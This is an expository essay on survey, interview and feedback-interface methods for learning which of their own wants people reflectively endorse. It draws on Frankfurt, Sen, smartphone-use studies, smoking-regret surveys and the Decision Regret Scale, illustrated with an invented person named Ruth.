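# Asking people which of their wants they endorse: methods for surveys, interviews and feedback interfaces

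## What it means to endorse a want, and why people have to be asked

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of one of their own wants or choices after considering it. People often have wants they don't approve of. Economists who infer welfare from purchases and video platforms that count clicks can't tell from those records which wants people endorse, so somebody has to ask. The methods range from a single survey question about ideal wants, through questions about regret and exercises in reflection, to group deliberation and interviews conducted by a language model. The main difficulty with all of them is that the answer may come from the wording or the interviewer rather than from the person's own view.

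Ruth, an invented person, watches short videos on her phone for two hours each night and wishes she did not want to.

### Wants about wants

Ruth's want for another video is a first-order want, a want for a thing or an activity. Her wish to be free of it is a second-order preference, a preference about her own wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the distinction famous. His *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who takes a drug while insisting that the force moving him to take it is not his own. It contrasts him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them he acts on. Ruth resembles the addict, in a milder way, but a log of her viewing would look the same if she were a wanton.

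Frankfurt also separates wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act, which he calls a second-order volition. The teaching notes *Frankfurt's Theory* give his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and might want to feel the craving, so as to understand it, without wanting to end up taking drugs. A questionnaire can easily miss this difference. Ruth might want the urge to watch gone, or she might not mind it so long as she goes to bed anyway, and the question "Do you wish you wanted this less?" does not distinguish the two. The economist Jun Hyun Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, settles the matter by definition, so that to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one held it. A husband who willingly washes the dishes while hating every minute has the right preference in Ji's sense, though his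 wife may still be upset about his desires.

Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences*, which appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974), put Frankfurt's idea in terms of preference: the addict has preferences that he does not prefer to have. The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar structure from another direction. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, was attacking the picture of human beings in economic models. In a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he complains that economists give a person a single preference ordering and make it stand for their interests, their welfare, their idea of what they should do and their actual choices. His remedy was to rank the rankings themselves. For Ruth, two rankings are enough:

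- Ranking 1: videos above bed.
- Ranking 2: bed above videos.

She acts on Ranking 1 but places Ranking 2 above it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, gives an everyday example, "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". It adds that such a ranking can change behaviour, since someone may order the vegetarian dish while still preferring the lamb. Sen wanted such rankings for moral judgments, but they fit Ruth's complaint about her evenings just as well, though it may not be a moral one.

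Ruth's second-order preference does not necessarily show what she really wants, and having it does not yet amount to endorsing or rejecting a want. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are simply more desires, and that adding them to a conflict creates more competing desires without giving any of them a special place. This seems right, since Ruth's wish may be a mood, or an opinion she picked up from an article about phones. She could even have the wish and judge, all things considered, that she would be better off without it. The definition of endorsement therefore depends heavily on the words "after considering it", and researchers can mean quite different things by them.

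### Four things to ask Ruth

A researcher who asks Ruth whether she endorses her viewing could be after any of four things, and her answers need not match.

One is regret about a past choice. On Wednesday morning the researcher asks Ruth whether she wishes she had done something else on Tuesday night. She doesn't, because Tuesday was a miserable day and the videos made her laugh. Regret is about a particular evening and its circumstances, so Ruth can be glad she watched the videos that night and still dislike the habit.

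Her dislike of the habit is a lasting wish about her own wants. When asked whether she would like to want these videos less, she immediately says yes, and she would have said so in any month of the past year.

But a standing wish may rest on a mistake, so a judgment made with better information can differ from it. A commenter under the forum post *Wanting to Want* gives the example of Mimi, who is upset about wanting heroin but would probably be much less upset about wanting an imaginary drug without most of heroin's bad effects. Ruth dislikes her want mainly because she believes the videos make her lose sleep. Suppose she keeps a sleep diary for a month, leaves the phone alone on half the nights, and finds that she falls asleep no earlier on those nights. After reading the diary, she says the want is fine.

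The last target is a judgment that survives reasons and objections as well as facts. A friend reminds Ruth that she also wants to keep up with her sister, who lives abroad and is free only in the evenings, and asks how that fits with two hours of videos. Ruth replies that she can call at weekends, then admits that she never does. The friend then argues the other side, asking whether two hours of novels would bother her. They would not, so Ruth decides that part of her old wish was just embarrassment and drops that part. She ends up approving of half an hour of videos a night and rejecting the rest.

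Ruth has now given four answers: no regret, a wish to be rid of the want, approval, and approval of a quarter of the viewing. She has not lied or made a mistake in any of them. Even the last two disagree, though both are considered judgments, meaning that she gave them with time, relevant information and attention to reasons. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a survey report that "most users endorse their viewing" unless it also gives the question.

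### Why behaviour is not enough

Many economists would watch what Ruth does instead of asking her. Her revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants. If she could go to bed but chooses to watch videos, she has revealed a preference for the videos.

Sen objects that this result follows from the definitions. Anyone who chooses consistently, as Ruth does, will appear to maximize their own utility, whether they are an egoist or "a raving altruist". Suppose Ruth instead deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday. The theorist then has to conclude that she is inconsistent or that her preferences are changing, and cannot conclude that she has one steady preference and disowns it. Sen writes that the approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because choice is not the only source of information about preference, and too much because a choice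 may be a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare is just one.

A richer theory of choice does not clearly solve this problem. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, a working draft, Silva-Leander (2011) gives each person two rankings, one self-centred and one reasoned, and shows that a single observed choice fits several combinations of the two. He then adds assumptions to make choices informative. Under one of these, coherence, if a person picks *x* while *y* is available, the probability that either ranking puts *y* strictly above *x* is zero. If Ruth's second-order preference counts as a reasoned ranking, she violates coherence, because that ranking puts bed strictly above videos and at ten o'clock she picks the videos. The assumption that makes choices informative therefore excludes the sort of person whose endorsement is in doubt.

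Better behavioural evidence than the viewing log is what Ruth does to her own future options. If she locks the phone in a drawer at six in the evening, she seems to reject the want. But this evidence is still hard to interpret because, as Ji points out, what people want from the outcome strongly affects choices of this kind. For example, Ruth may lock the phone away because she has an early train the next morning.

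Leaving the drawer open is harder still to interpret. Ji's model sets outcomes aside and gives the act of choosing option *x* from a menu *A* the value

V(*x*, *A*) = v(*x*) − v(r(*A*))

Here v measures how good an option is by the person's own ideal ranking, and r(*A*) is the option on the menu against which she measures her choice. Take the invented values v(bed) = 10 and v(videos) = 2. If Ruth takes pride in resisting, she measures herself against the worst option, so going to bed with the phone in reach is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If she dreads giving in, she measures herself against the best option, so going to bed is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and watching is worth 2 − 10 = −8. With the phone locked away, bed is the only option and is worth 0 either way. Ruth therefore leaves the phone on the table in the first case and has good reason to lock it up in the second, although her ideal is the same in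 both. In the first case, an observer who took the unlocked phone as a sign that she approved of watching would be wrong.

Ji does describe a laboratory setting in which choices reveal a ranking of preferences more directly. A participant sees the past choices of several candidates and picks one to divide a sum of money, knowing that the division will affect the participant's own payoff. But that participant is ranking other people's preferences for gain, whereas Ruth is in conflict over her own. Sen held that observed choices alone could not show the role of commitment in behaviour. *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes him as saying that researchers also need "introspection and discussion".

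### Why asking is not simple either

A stated preference is what a person says they want when someone asks. Ruth may say "I would like to want this less" about her phone simply because it is the respectable thing to say. She might believe it is good to have that preference without having it, and she may not be able to tell the difference herself.

A deeper worry is that she may have had no answer before the question came. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised it in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). The possibilities range from people having well-formed values on nearly every matter, so that the researcher only has to word the question properly, to people holding a few basic values and having to work out the rest on the spot. Paul Slovic, also a psychologist, argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people form many of the preferences collected in surveys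 and experiments as they answer. His best evidence is the preference reversal. When offered one bet with a high chance of a small prize and another with a low chance of a large prize, many people choose the safer bet but name a higher selling price for the riskier one. Asking which bet they "really" prefer does not resolve this, because choosing and pricing give opposite answers.

Similarly, a national survey in *Deciding to Consume, 2* (2023) found that people would demand far more money to give up platforms such as Facebook and YouTube than they would pay to use them. The chapter suggests that people may spend time on these platforms but, on reflection, not be willing to pay much for them, which fits Ruth well. It also allows that both figures may be protests, the low one against paying for something that used to be free and the high one of a different kind. A researcher who asked only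 one of the two money questions would have got a clear result and missed the disparity.

The economist Charles Plott defended the rival view, called the discovered preference hypothesis, in the 1990s. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice to find them. In his view, their first answers to an unfamiliar task are impulsive and noisy, but with repetition, feedback and something at stake, their choices begin to look as if they follow a consistent ordering. If he is right, the reversals mostly reflect inexperience with the task.

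If Ruth discovers her preferences, as Plott's view holds, her answers to differently worded questions should become more consistent as she gains experience. If she constructs them, her answers should keep changing with the wording. Ruth has watched videos on hundreds of evenings and experienced the morning after each, so she has quite plausibly discovered whether she regrets them. But she has never spent an evening without wanting the videos, so her standing wish not to want them gets almost no feedback, and the conditions under which Plott expects preferences to settle are mostly missing. It is therefore safer to assume that answers to second-order questions are at least partly constructed, and researchers should ask these questions in more than one way and on more than one day. Whether a constructed preference can still be a person's own is a separate dispute.

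Some of the four targets are harder to reach than others. A short question is enough to collect a regret or a standing wish, though the answer may not be useful. For the other two targets, the method has to provide something like a sleep diary or an argumentative friend for Ruth, which a short question cannot do.

| What the researcher is after | Ruth's answer | Methods that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
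| Regret about a past choice | She does not regret Tuesday night | Regret questions and scales; ratings after a session |
| A standing wish about one's wants | She wishes she wanted the videos less | Direct questions about ideal wants; endorsement questions in a feedback interface |
| A judgment made with better information | She approves of the want | Reflective prompts that come with relevant facts; group deliberation with briefing material |
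| A judgment that survives reasons and objections | She approves of half an hour and rejects the rest | Confrontation with inconsistent choices; group deliberation; reflective interviews, including those that a language model leads |

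## Asking directly about ideal wants

The easiest way to learn which wants Ruth endorses is to ask her what she would like to want. Her answer is an ideal preference, which is what a person says they would like to want or choose, as opposed to what they usually choose. She can answer in ten seconds, so most of the effort goes into writing the question. "Do you wish you used your phone less?" is a bad question because it doesn't specify which use it means. Ruth also calls her sister on her phone, so a yes could refer to almost anything she does with it. She also can't tell whether to answer for this evening or for the past year. And because the question mentions only using the phone less, it encourages her to agree.

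### Object, standpoint and comparison

A question can be about an item, a habit or a whole feed, and Ruth's answer about one does not determine her answers about the others. She might approve of nearly every video individually but still reject spending two hours a night watching them. Or she might be content with the two hours but dislike the mix of videos the app offers her.

The standpoint is the position from which Ruth answers. If the researcher asks what she would like now, at ten o'clock with the phone in her hand, she will probably report her want for another video. If asked how she feels in general, she will report her standing wish. Asking about an ideal day is trickier, because on hers she is walking in the mountains with her sister and never looks at a video. That answer doesn't show how she regards watching on a wet Tuesday after work. It is safer to ask about an ordinary day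 that went the way she would like.

In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) ask whether a user's real wants are reflected in the most recent moment or in some weighted average over a day, a week or a year, and they don't claim to know. Most of their paper is an invented dialogue between technology executives. One executive proposes that users look back over a timeline of their activities and rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each matches what they would like their ideal self to do. Another replies that people sometimes just want to indulge and that nobody should make them feel bad about it. That seems a fair complaint, at least about the phrase "ideal self", because users may picture an ideal self who reads Tolstoy every night and have no wish to be that person.

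The question needs a comparison so that Ruth can answer "more", "less" or "about the same". Her answer often depends on what would fill the time. She may want fewer videos if the alternative is sleep, but the same number if it is ironing.

The wordings below are invented.

| Weak wording | What goes wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Do you wish you used your phone less? | The object is too broad, the standpoint is missing and only one direction is on offer | Think of the short videos you watch in the evening. In general, would you like to want them more than you do, less than you do, or about as much? |
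| Would your ideal self watch these videos? | Ruth may describe a saint | On an ordinary working day that went the way you would like, how long would you watch short videos, and what would you do with the rest of the evening? |
| Would you like better videos in your feed? | Hardly anyone will say no | Divide ten coins among these eight kinds of video, according to how much of each you would like in your feed. |

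Only the first of the better wordings is about a want; the other two are about what Ruth would like to do or see. Most published questions are also about behaviour or content, probably because "would you like to want" is awkward and some respondents will hear it as "would you like".

### How much less would be ideal

For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, and they answered four surveys three weeks apart. The main question, printed in an appendix, opens with a statement that some people feel they use their smartphone too much and would ideally use it less, while others are happy with their use or would ideally use it more. Respondents then said whether they had used theirs too much, too little or the right amount over the past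 three weeks. Those who answered too much or too little gave the percentage by which they would ideally have cut or increased their use.

This question is well made because its object is clear, its period is definite, and its opening makes any answer acceptable. On average, people said they would ideally have used their phones 19.0% less. But answers ranged from giving up the phone entirely to using it 70% more, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points, so the average describes few people closely.

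Answers given as percentages can also mislead researchers when people misjudge their current use. Suppose Ruth watches for 120 minutes a night but believes she watches for 60. She would like to watch for 30, so she answers "50% less". A researcher who applies her answer to the recorded 120 minutes concludes that her ideal is 60 minutes, twice what she meant. Showing people their recorded use before asking would mostly avoid this.

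The average answer also differed by nearly five percentage points when the same survey asked about 2019 instead of the past three weeks. This may well reflect a real change, since the coronavirus pandemic had begun in between and many people were using their phones more.

Allcott and colleagues also sent a version by text message: "In the past 24 hours, would you ideally have used your phone less?" People replied on a scale from 1 to 10. The lowest answer covers both people who were content and people who wished they had used their phone more. Because the question asks about only one day, the answers are closer to regret about that day than to a view of the habit.

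People's answers about their ideal use are somewhat related to what they go on to do. In one randomly selected group that could set daily time limits on their apps, 78% set limits that would restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. The group spent 22 minutes a day less, or 16%, on the six apps the experiment focused on. But the correlation between wanting to cut down and the tightness of a person's limits was only 0.218, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. This is not an independent check either, because the surveys had walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues suspect that the limits would have had a smaller effect otherwise. Wanting to cut down was even less correlated (0.112) with how much money people thought having the limits was worth. Ideal-use answers correlated most strongly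 with other questionnaire answers, such as those on a scale of smartphone addiction (0.435).

These weak correlations suggest that a single percentage is a poor guide to how strongly a particular person objects to their own habit. They do not show that the ideal answers were false, since a time limit is as hard to interpret as Ruth's locked drawer.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

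In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked about ideal preferences for individual items. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, people answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

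Ruth might take the second question to mean "How much do you wish you wanted to read this?" or "How much would you want to read this if you had a free afternoon?" If she takes it the second way, a higher answer would show that she is short of time, not that her wants conflict. The capital letters also suggest to people that their two answers should differ.

Khambatta and colleagues used the answers to train two sets of models. From a person's reactions to 42 of the posts, one set predicted which of ten other articles that person would actually most want to read, and the other predicted which they would ideally most want to read. In a pre-registered experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 posts and were randomly assigned to receive one article recommended by the actual-preference models, recommended by the ideal-preference models or drawn at random. Everyone then had to read the article,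 whether or not they had chosen to, so that self-selection could not skew the ratings.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model recommended different articles. The ratings are averages on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Recommendation from actual preferences | Recommendation from ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
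| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked less on the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but had a higher opinion of them. They also said they would pay about a fifth more per month for the service. This is good evidence that answers about ideal wants contain information that answers about actual wants do not. Models that started from the same reactions picked different articles depending on which answers they had learned from, and readers responded differently to those articles.

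It is less certain that the readers were better off, as the paper's title claims. The ideal-preference models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference models were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. A person who believes that people ought to read about finance will say that she ideally wants to, and will say afterward that it did her good. Both answers could come from that belief. The payment was hypothetical, the experience lasted for one article, and the only real choice in the experiment favored the actual-preference models. The people in the main experiment also never stated their own ideals, and the models guessed them from what other people had said.

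### Curating a feed for somebody else

People who rate articles one at a time can't express preferences about the mix of articles in a feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young Americans arranged whole feeds, and one participant put Fox News and CNN posts side by side so that the reader would not keep getting one kind of content.

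The study began with a survey. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they would like in their ideal feed. The coins are useful because someone who wants more of everything has to decide what to give up. But "similar" is vague, because posts can resemble each other in topic, source or tone.

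Kim and colleagues counted a person as having a gap between stated and revealed preferences if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content one coin or none. They screened out the four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who could talk about having one. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is. Of the 38 otherwise eligible people, 34 had one, but the 38 were paid members of an online panel, and splitting ten coins evenly over eight posts gives each post only 1.25, so a single coin is hardly a rejection. The screening also affects one of the reported findings. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. This is partly to be expected, because they were selected for engaging with content they had given few coins.

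Kim and colleagues then interviewed 20 participants, aged 19 to 24, for about an hour each. Each participant chose one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They described what an ideal feed should offer that person, then arranged posts from a set of 15 and discarded those they did not want, explaining their choices aloud. Afterwards they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by engagement, and most preferred their own. The participants' feeds put trustworthy sources nearer the top and resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did.

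The persona was meant to reduce socially desirable answers, since participants didn't have to judge their own feeds. It probably helps with that, but it also changes the question to what people would choose for someone else. If Ruth had to pick an evening of videos for a stranger, she might leave out the silly ones because he ought to get some sleep, though she would be annoyed if anyone did the same to her. Some participants reasoned in similar ways in the interviews. One discarded a dark post because the persona didn't need to deal with something like that. Two others curated as if they ran the company and arranged the feed to hold people's attention. Kim and colleagues say they wanted judgments about what should guide a feed, and they acknowledge that the persona may have moved people further from how they think about their own feeds. In their favour, participants' coin allocations in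 the survey resembled the feeds they built more than they resembled the engagement ranking. A researcher who wants to know what Ruth endorses for herself would still have to ask about her own feed, and could use the persona to see whether her standards change when she chooses for someone else.

### When people misreport what drives them

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges asking people questions of this kind. In the study, 50 people who handle email at work played a project manager at a large technology company. The researchers wrote 16 situations with a language model's help, varying the email's urgency, the effort needed to write it, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs of situations and picked the email in each pair that they would rather have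 an AI draft. Participants then ranked the four factors by importance.

Participants ranked urgency first among the four factors. Across the 16 situations, however, urgency had a correlation of about zero with how strongly they preferred help, while effort had the highest correlation, at 0.597. Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the 750 choices with simple rules. Weights taken from the stated ranking predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from the choices themselves. The researchers conclude that designers should learn from behaviour because asking people actively misleads designers.

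The finding is real but smaller than it sounds. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the stated-preference rule exaggerated the difference by giving urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. The best and worst rules differed by only about 27 choices out of 750, and the best rule had an advantage because its weights came from the same choices it was predicting. The pooled correlation could also hide disagreement between people. If half of them want help with urgent emails and the other half insist on writing those themselves, the correlation is zero even though urgency matters to everyone.

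The exit survey had problems too. Participants ranked the factors by how much they mattered to whether an email is "worth drafting", which may not be the same as whether they want an AI to draft it. The form listed urgency first and effort second, and people ranked them in that order. List order can't fully explain the ranking, though, because when people described their reasons in their own words, 66% mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort. While making the choices, they had mentioned urgency in only 20.3% of their explanations. It looks as though people, looking back, overstated how much deadlines had mattered.

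### Witnesses and authorities

People may be right about what they endorse even if they are poor at identifying what drives their choices. Lai and colleagues judged the stated ranking by how well it predicted choices, which is the right test for guessing which emails people will hand over. The ideal answers in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues would fail that test, since ideal recommendations drew fewer clicks, but those answers were supposed to differ from what people clicked on.

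Suppose Ruth believes she watches videos because her work tires her out, but her viewing log shows that she watches just as long on Sundays, when she doesn't work. The log is good evidence that she is wrong about the cause, but not evidence against her wish to want the videos less, because that wish isn't a claim about causes. So a person can be wrong about why she does something and still be the authority on which of her motives she approves of.

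I think this reply succeeds for a bare wish and gets weaker as soon as a reason comes attached. 

Suppose Ruth says instead that she is fine with wanting the videos because they help her recover from hard days. She has endorsed recovering from hard days. The log could change her mind, as the sleep diary did, and a researcher who wrote down only "fine" would never know that her approval depended on a mistake. Similarly, if a manager approves of handing urgent emails to an AI but actually hands over the laborious ones, he has endorsed a habit he does not have, and the researcher still needs to ask about his actual habit.

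The explanations that Lai and colleagues offer for the error also apply here. They suggest that stressful, urgent emails come to mind more easily, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking. If wanting to sound respectable can distort people's answers about causes, it can distort their answers about ideals at least as easily. Lai and colleagues could compare the ranking with 750 choices, but Ruth's choices can't be used to check her wish, because they are what the wish is about. Nobody else is better placed to say what she endorses, but her answer to a stranger's survey could still be wrong.

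People are worse at some parts of the answer than others. In *Digital Addiction*, the control group predicted their use of the six apps for the coming weeks after a reminder of their recent use, and their predictions were too low by only 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. Being able to predict fairly accurately how much they would use their phones doesn't mean they could explain why.

A researcher should therefore keep reasons out of the question about the want. If Ruth answers "Do you wish you relied less on videos to unwind?", she also accepts that she watches them to unwind. It is better to ask first whether she would like to want the videos less, and then ask why in a separate question. If her reason conflicts with her log, the researcher can show her the log and ask about the wish again.

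## Measuring regret: questions, scales and session ratings

Ruth's regret is more reliable evidence than her wish to want the videos less, because it is about evenings she has actually had. A regret measure is a question or scale that asks whether a person wishes they had chosen otherwise. Researchers have asked smokers, cancer patients and phone users such questions, and the answers depend heavily on which choice people imagine undoing.

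The word "regret" can also apply to either an outcome or the way a person made a decision, a distinction that *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) draws from psychological research. If Ruth watches videos until one in the morning and sleeps through her alarm, she may regret the outcome. If she opens the app without meaning to, she may regret that even if she sleeps well. In both cases she compares what she did with something else she could have done, so she wouldn't regret a dull evening if she had no alternative.

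### Doing it over again

The best-known regret question is about smoking. In the last three months of 2002, Fong, Hammond and colleagues surveyed over 8,000 adult smokers by telephone in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia (*The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries*, 2004). They asked smokers whether they agreed with the statement "If you had to do it over again ..." About 90% agreed or agreed strongly, and the figure hardly differed between countries.

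Later surveys also found that most smokers regretted starting, though often a smaller share. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) lists results of 79% in Malaysia, 92% in Thailand and 85% in a 2010 American survey, and reports 71.5% from its own 2014 survey of 1,331 American smokers. *High regret among people who smoke reinforces strong support for smokefree legislation* (Hoek, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% for New Zealand in 2023.

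The drop in the American figure from 91% in the 2002 survey to about 71% in 2014 may reflect a change in the question rather than a decline in regret. In 2014, Nayak and colleagues asked "If you had it to do over again, would you start smoking cigarettes?" and offered "yes", "no" and "don't know". About 8% said yes and about 21% chose "don't know". Among the people who gave a definite answer, about 90% regretted starting, almost the same as in 2002. The extra option could account for the entire drop, although the 2014 survey also used a web panel instead of the telephone. The direction of the wording may matter too. Smokers had to say no to express regret in 2014, but in 2002 they expressed it by agreeing, and some people agree with nearly anything an interviewer reads to them.

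Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the 2014 survey, argued that people form many preferences as they answer. The 21% may be smokers who had no answer before they were asked, though some may just have wanted to get to the next question.

"Over again" also leaves open whether the smoker goes back knowing what he knows now. Suppose Martin started smoking at 16 to get to know people at his first job. He wouldn't start if he knew what he knows at 60, but he almost certainly would if he were back in that job with the knowledge and worries of a 16-year-old. If he says he wouldn't start again, he is probably using hindsight, and his answer doesn't show whether he thinks he decided badly at the time.

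Nayak and colleagues asked smokers how they had started. Those who said they had started without much thought had 2.8 times the odds of regretting it, compared with those who said they had thought about it. This may mean that careless choices lead to regret or, equally, that people who regret smoking remember their first cigarette as a careless one. Answers to both questions collected on the same day can't show which explanation is right.

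The smoking question is also about starting to smoke, which is different from wanting to smoke now. In New Zealand, 84% of smokers wanted to stop and 74% regretted starting, so at least a tenth wanted to stop without expressing regret about starting. Martin could be one of them if he met his oldest friends through smoking. On its own, the 90% figure is evidence only about the decision to start, which many smokers made decades ago, but Fong and colleagues treat it as evidence against economists who assume that smoking serves the smoker's welfare.

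### Five statements about a decision

A patient who has had an operation can regret it in more ways than one question can capture. Jamie Brehaut and colleagues developed the Decision Regret Scale for such cases, and it consists of five statements that patients rate from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Three of the statements are favourable to the decision and two are unfavourable. The researcher reverses the answers to the unfavourable ones by subtracting them from 6, so that a higher number always means more regret. The score is then

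score = (mean of the five answers − 1) × 25

and runs from 0 to 100.

The wording below comes from a version of Brehaut's scale for people who had cared for a cancer patient who died. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* (Haun, Schakowski and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this version on 361 caregivers. It covers all the decisions in a course of treatment, whereas Brehaut's original covers a single decision. The answers shown are invented.

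| Statement | Answer | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The decisions were right | 2 | 2 |
| I regret the choices that were made | 4 | 2 |
| I would go for the same choices if I had to do it over again | 3 | 3 |
| The choices did me a lot of harm | 4 | 2 |
| The decisions were wise ones | 2 | 2 |

The numbers in the last column add up to 11, so their mean is 2.2 and the score is (2.2 − 1) × 25 = 30. A researcher who forgets to reverse the second and fourth answers gets a mean of 3 and a score of 50.

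It isn't clear whether 30 is a high score. Haun and colleagues looked for a threshold for significant regret and arrived at 43, which 45% of their caregivers reached. But the scale was poor at separating people with significant regret from those without it. Its accuracy was 0.62 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The threshold also includes people who have expressed no particular regret. Choosing the middle answer every time gives a score of 50, and mildly agreeing with all five statements, including both "The decisions were right" and "I regret the choices that were made", gives 45.

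Adding up the answers makes sense only if the five statements measure roughly the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, a number that rises as people's answers to the items agree more closely. For five items that vary about equally and have an average correlation of *r* with one another,

α = 5*r* / (1 + 4*r*)

Haun and colleagues found an alpha of 0.83, which is good for such a short scale and corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.49 between statements. But the statements are not interchangeable. On the five-point scale, where higher numbers mean more regret, the statement about harm averaged 3.0 in their sample and the one about regret averaged 2.3. A widow may, for example, feel that her husband's last round of chemotherapy harmed her badly and still not wish they had refused it.

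The scale's items are not always this consistent with each other. In *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the scale to 452 patients in a Beijing hospital and found an alpha of 0.401, although the Chinese version had reached 0.826 when other researchers validated it. An alpha of 0.401 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.12 between items. Wang and colleagues warn readers to be cautious about their regret results and left regret out of their main analysis. They found no significant correlation between regret and how ready patients felt to make decisions, but they could easily have missed one with a scale this unreliable.

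One possible reason is that many patients answered "agree" to every statement or always chose the middle answer. Their answers to the favourable and unfavourable statements would then no longer move in opposite directions, and alpha would fall. Wang and colleagues multiplied by 5 instead of 25, so their scores run from 0 to 20, and the median was 9. A patient who answered "agree" every time would score exactly 9, and one who always chose the middle answer would score 10. This is a guess, and the patients may instead have had different decisions in mind. Nearly half had been through five or more cycles of chemotherapy, and treatment decisions recur during an illness like theirs.

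Test-retest reliability is how far the same people give the same answer when asked again. Brehaut and colleagues did not measure it in the original validation. Haun and colleagues had 60 caregivers answer twice, typically 12 weeks apart, and found an agreement of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. That is fairly stable, but most of these caregivers had lost their relative years before, so little was likely to happen in those 12 weeks to change their view of the treatment. Answers from a patient still waiting for scan results may be less stable.

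### Rating one session at a time

The Decision Regret Scale doesn't suit Ruth's evenings very well. She opens her phone dozens of times a day and makes few choices that she would call decisions. Guo and colleagues considered the scale for their study of phone use but chose a single statement instead, because people answering five items about every session would soon have stopped answering carefully.

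Researchers followed 17 Android users in the United States for a week in the summer of 2024. Software on each phone sampled periods when the screen was on. When participants opened an app during a sampled period, they saw the question "why are you here" with answers such as getting information, communicating with others and having no specific goal. The software then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants looked through the screenshots from each session and rated the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. Collecting the ratings in the evening avoided interrupting people and gave them time to think about what else they could have done.

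The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o model sort 34,313 screenshots from 664 sessions on five social media apps by what the person was doing. Its labels matched human labels about four times in five. People most regretted sessions in which they had opened an app with no goal. On social media, they regretted looking at recommended posts and comment threads more than sending messages or searching for something. A question about "phone use" or even "Instagram" would not have shown this difference, because one app can include all of these activities.

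Getting sidetracked added little to people's regret. Average regret was 2.87 when people opened an app to communicate and did only that, 3.02 when they also drifted into other things, and 3.95 when they had come to browse social media. So they regretted planned browsing more than browsing they drifted into on the way to a message, possibly because in the second case they had still sent the message.

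These ratings are better than a general question because they are about a specific session that the person can look at again. But the procedure could create some of the regret. If Ruth watched for forty minutes, the evening review shows her several hundred pictures of other people's kitchens, and she may well feel worse about the session than she would have without them. The prompt at the start could have a similar effect by making her notice that she had no reason to be there. Everyone in the study went through the same procedure, so there is no way to tell how much regret the procedure added.

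*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) instead collected ratings right after each session. For a week, 21 participants, mostly undergraduates, got a notification whenever they closed one of 12 apps. They rated their regret and said whether they had spent less or more time than they had intended, from "much less" to "much more". The phone recorded each session's actual length. Ahmed and colleagues used data from 1,445 sessions to compare the reported gap between intended and actual use with session length as explanations of regret. The coefficients measure how steeply regret rises with each.

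| Model | Gap between intended and actual use | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Both together | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The gap explains regret much better than duration does, but the comparison is unfair to duration because people reported both the gap and their regret in the same minute, after the session. If Ruth feels bad about a session, she can easily conclude that she had meant to stop earlier, even if she had nothing in mind when she opened the app. Her mood cannot change the recorded duration. A fairer test would ask Ruth how many minutes she intends to spend when she opens the app, then subtract her answer from the logged duration.

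Ahmed and colleagues also say the screenshot study shows that regret is highest when people depart from their original goal. The averages of 3.02 and 3.95 suggest the opposite, at least for people who meant to communicate. People can still regret doing what they intended if they don't approve of the intention.

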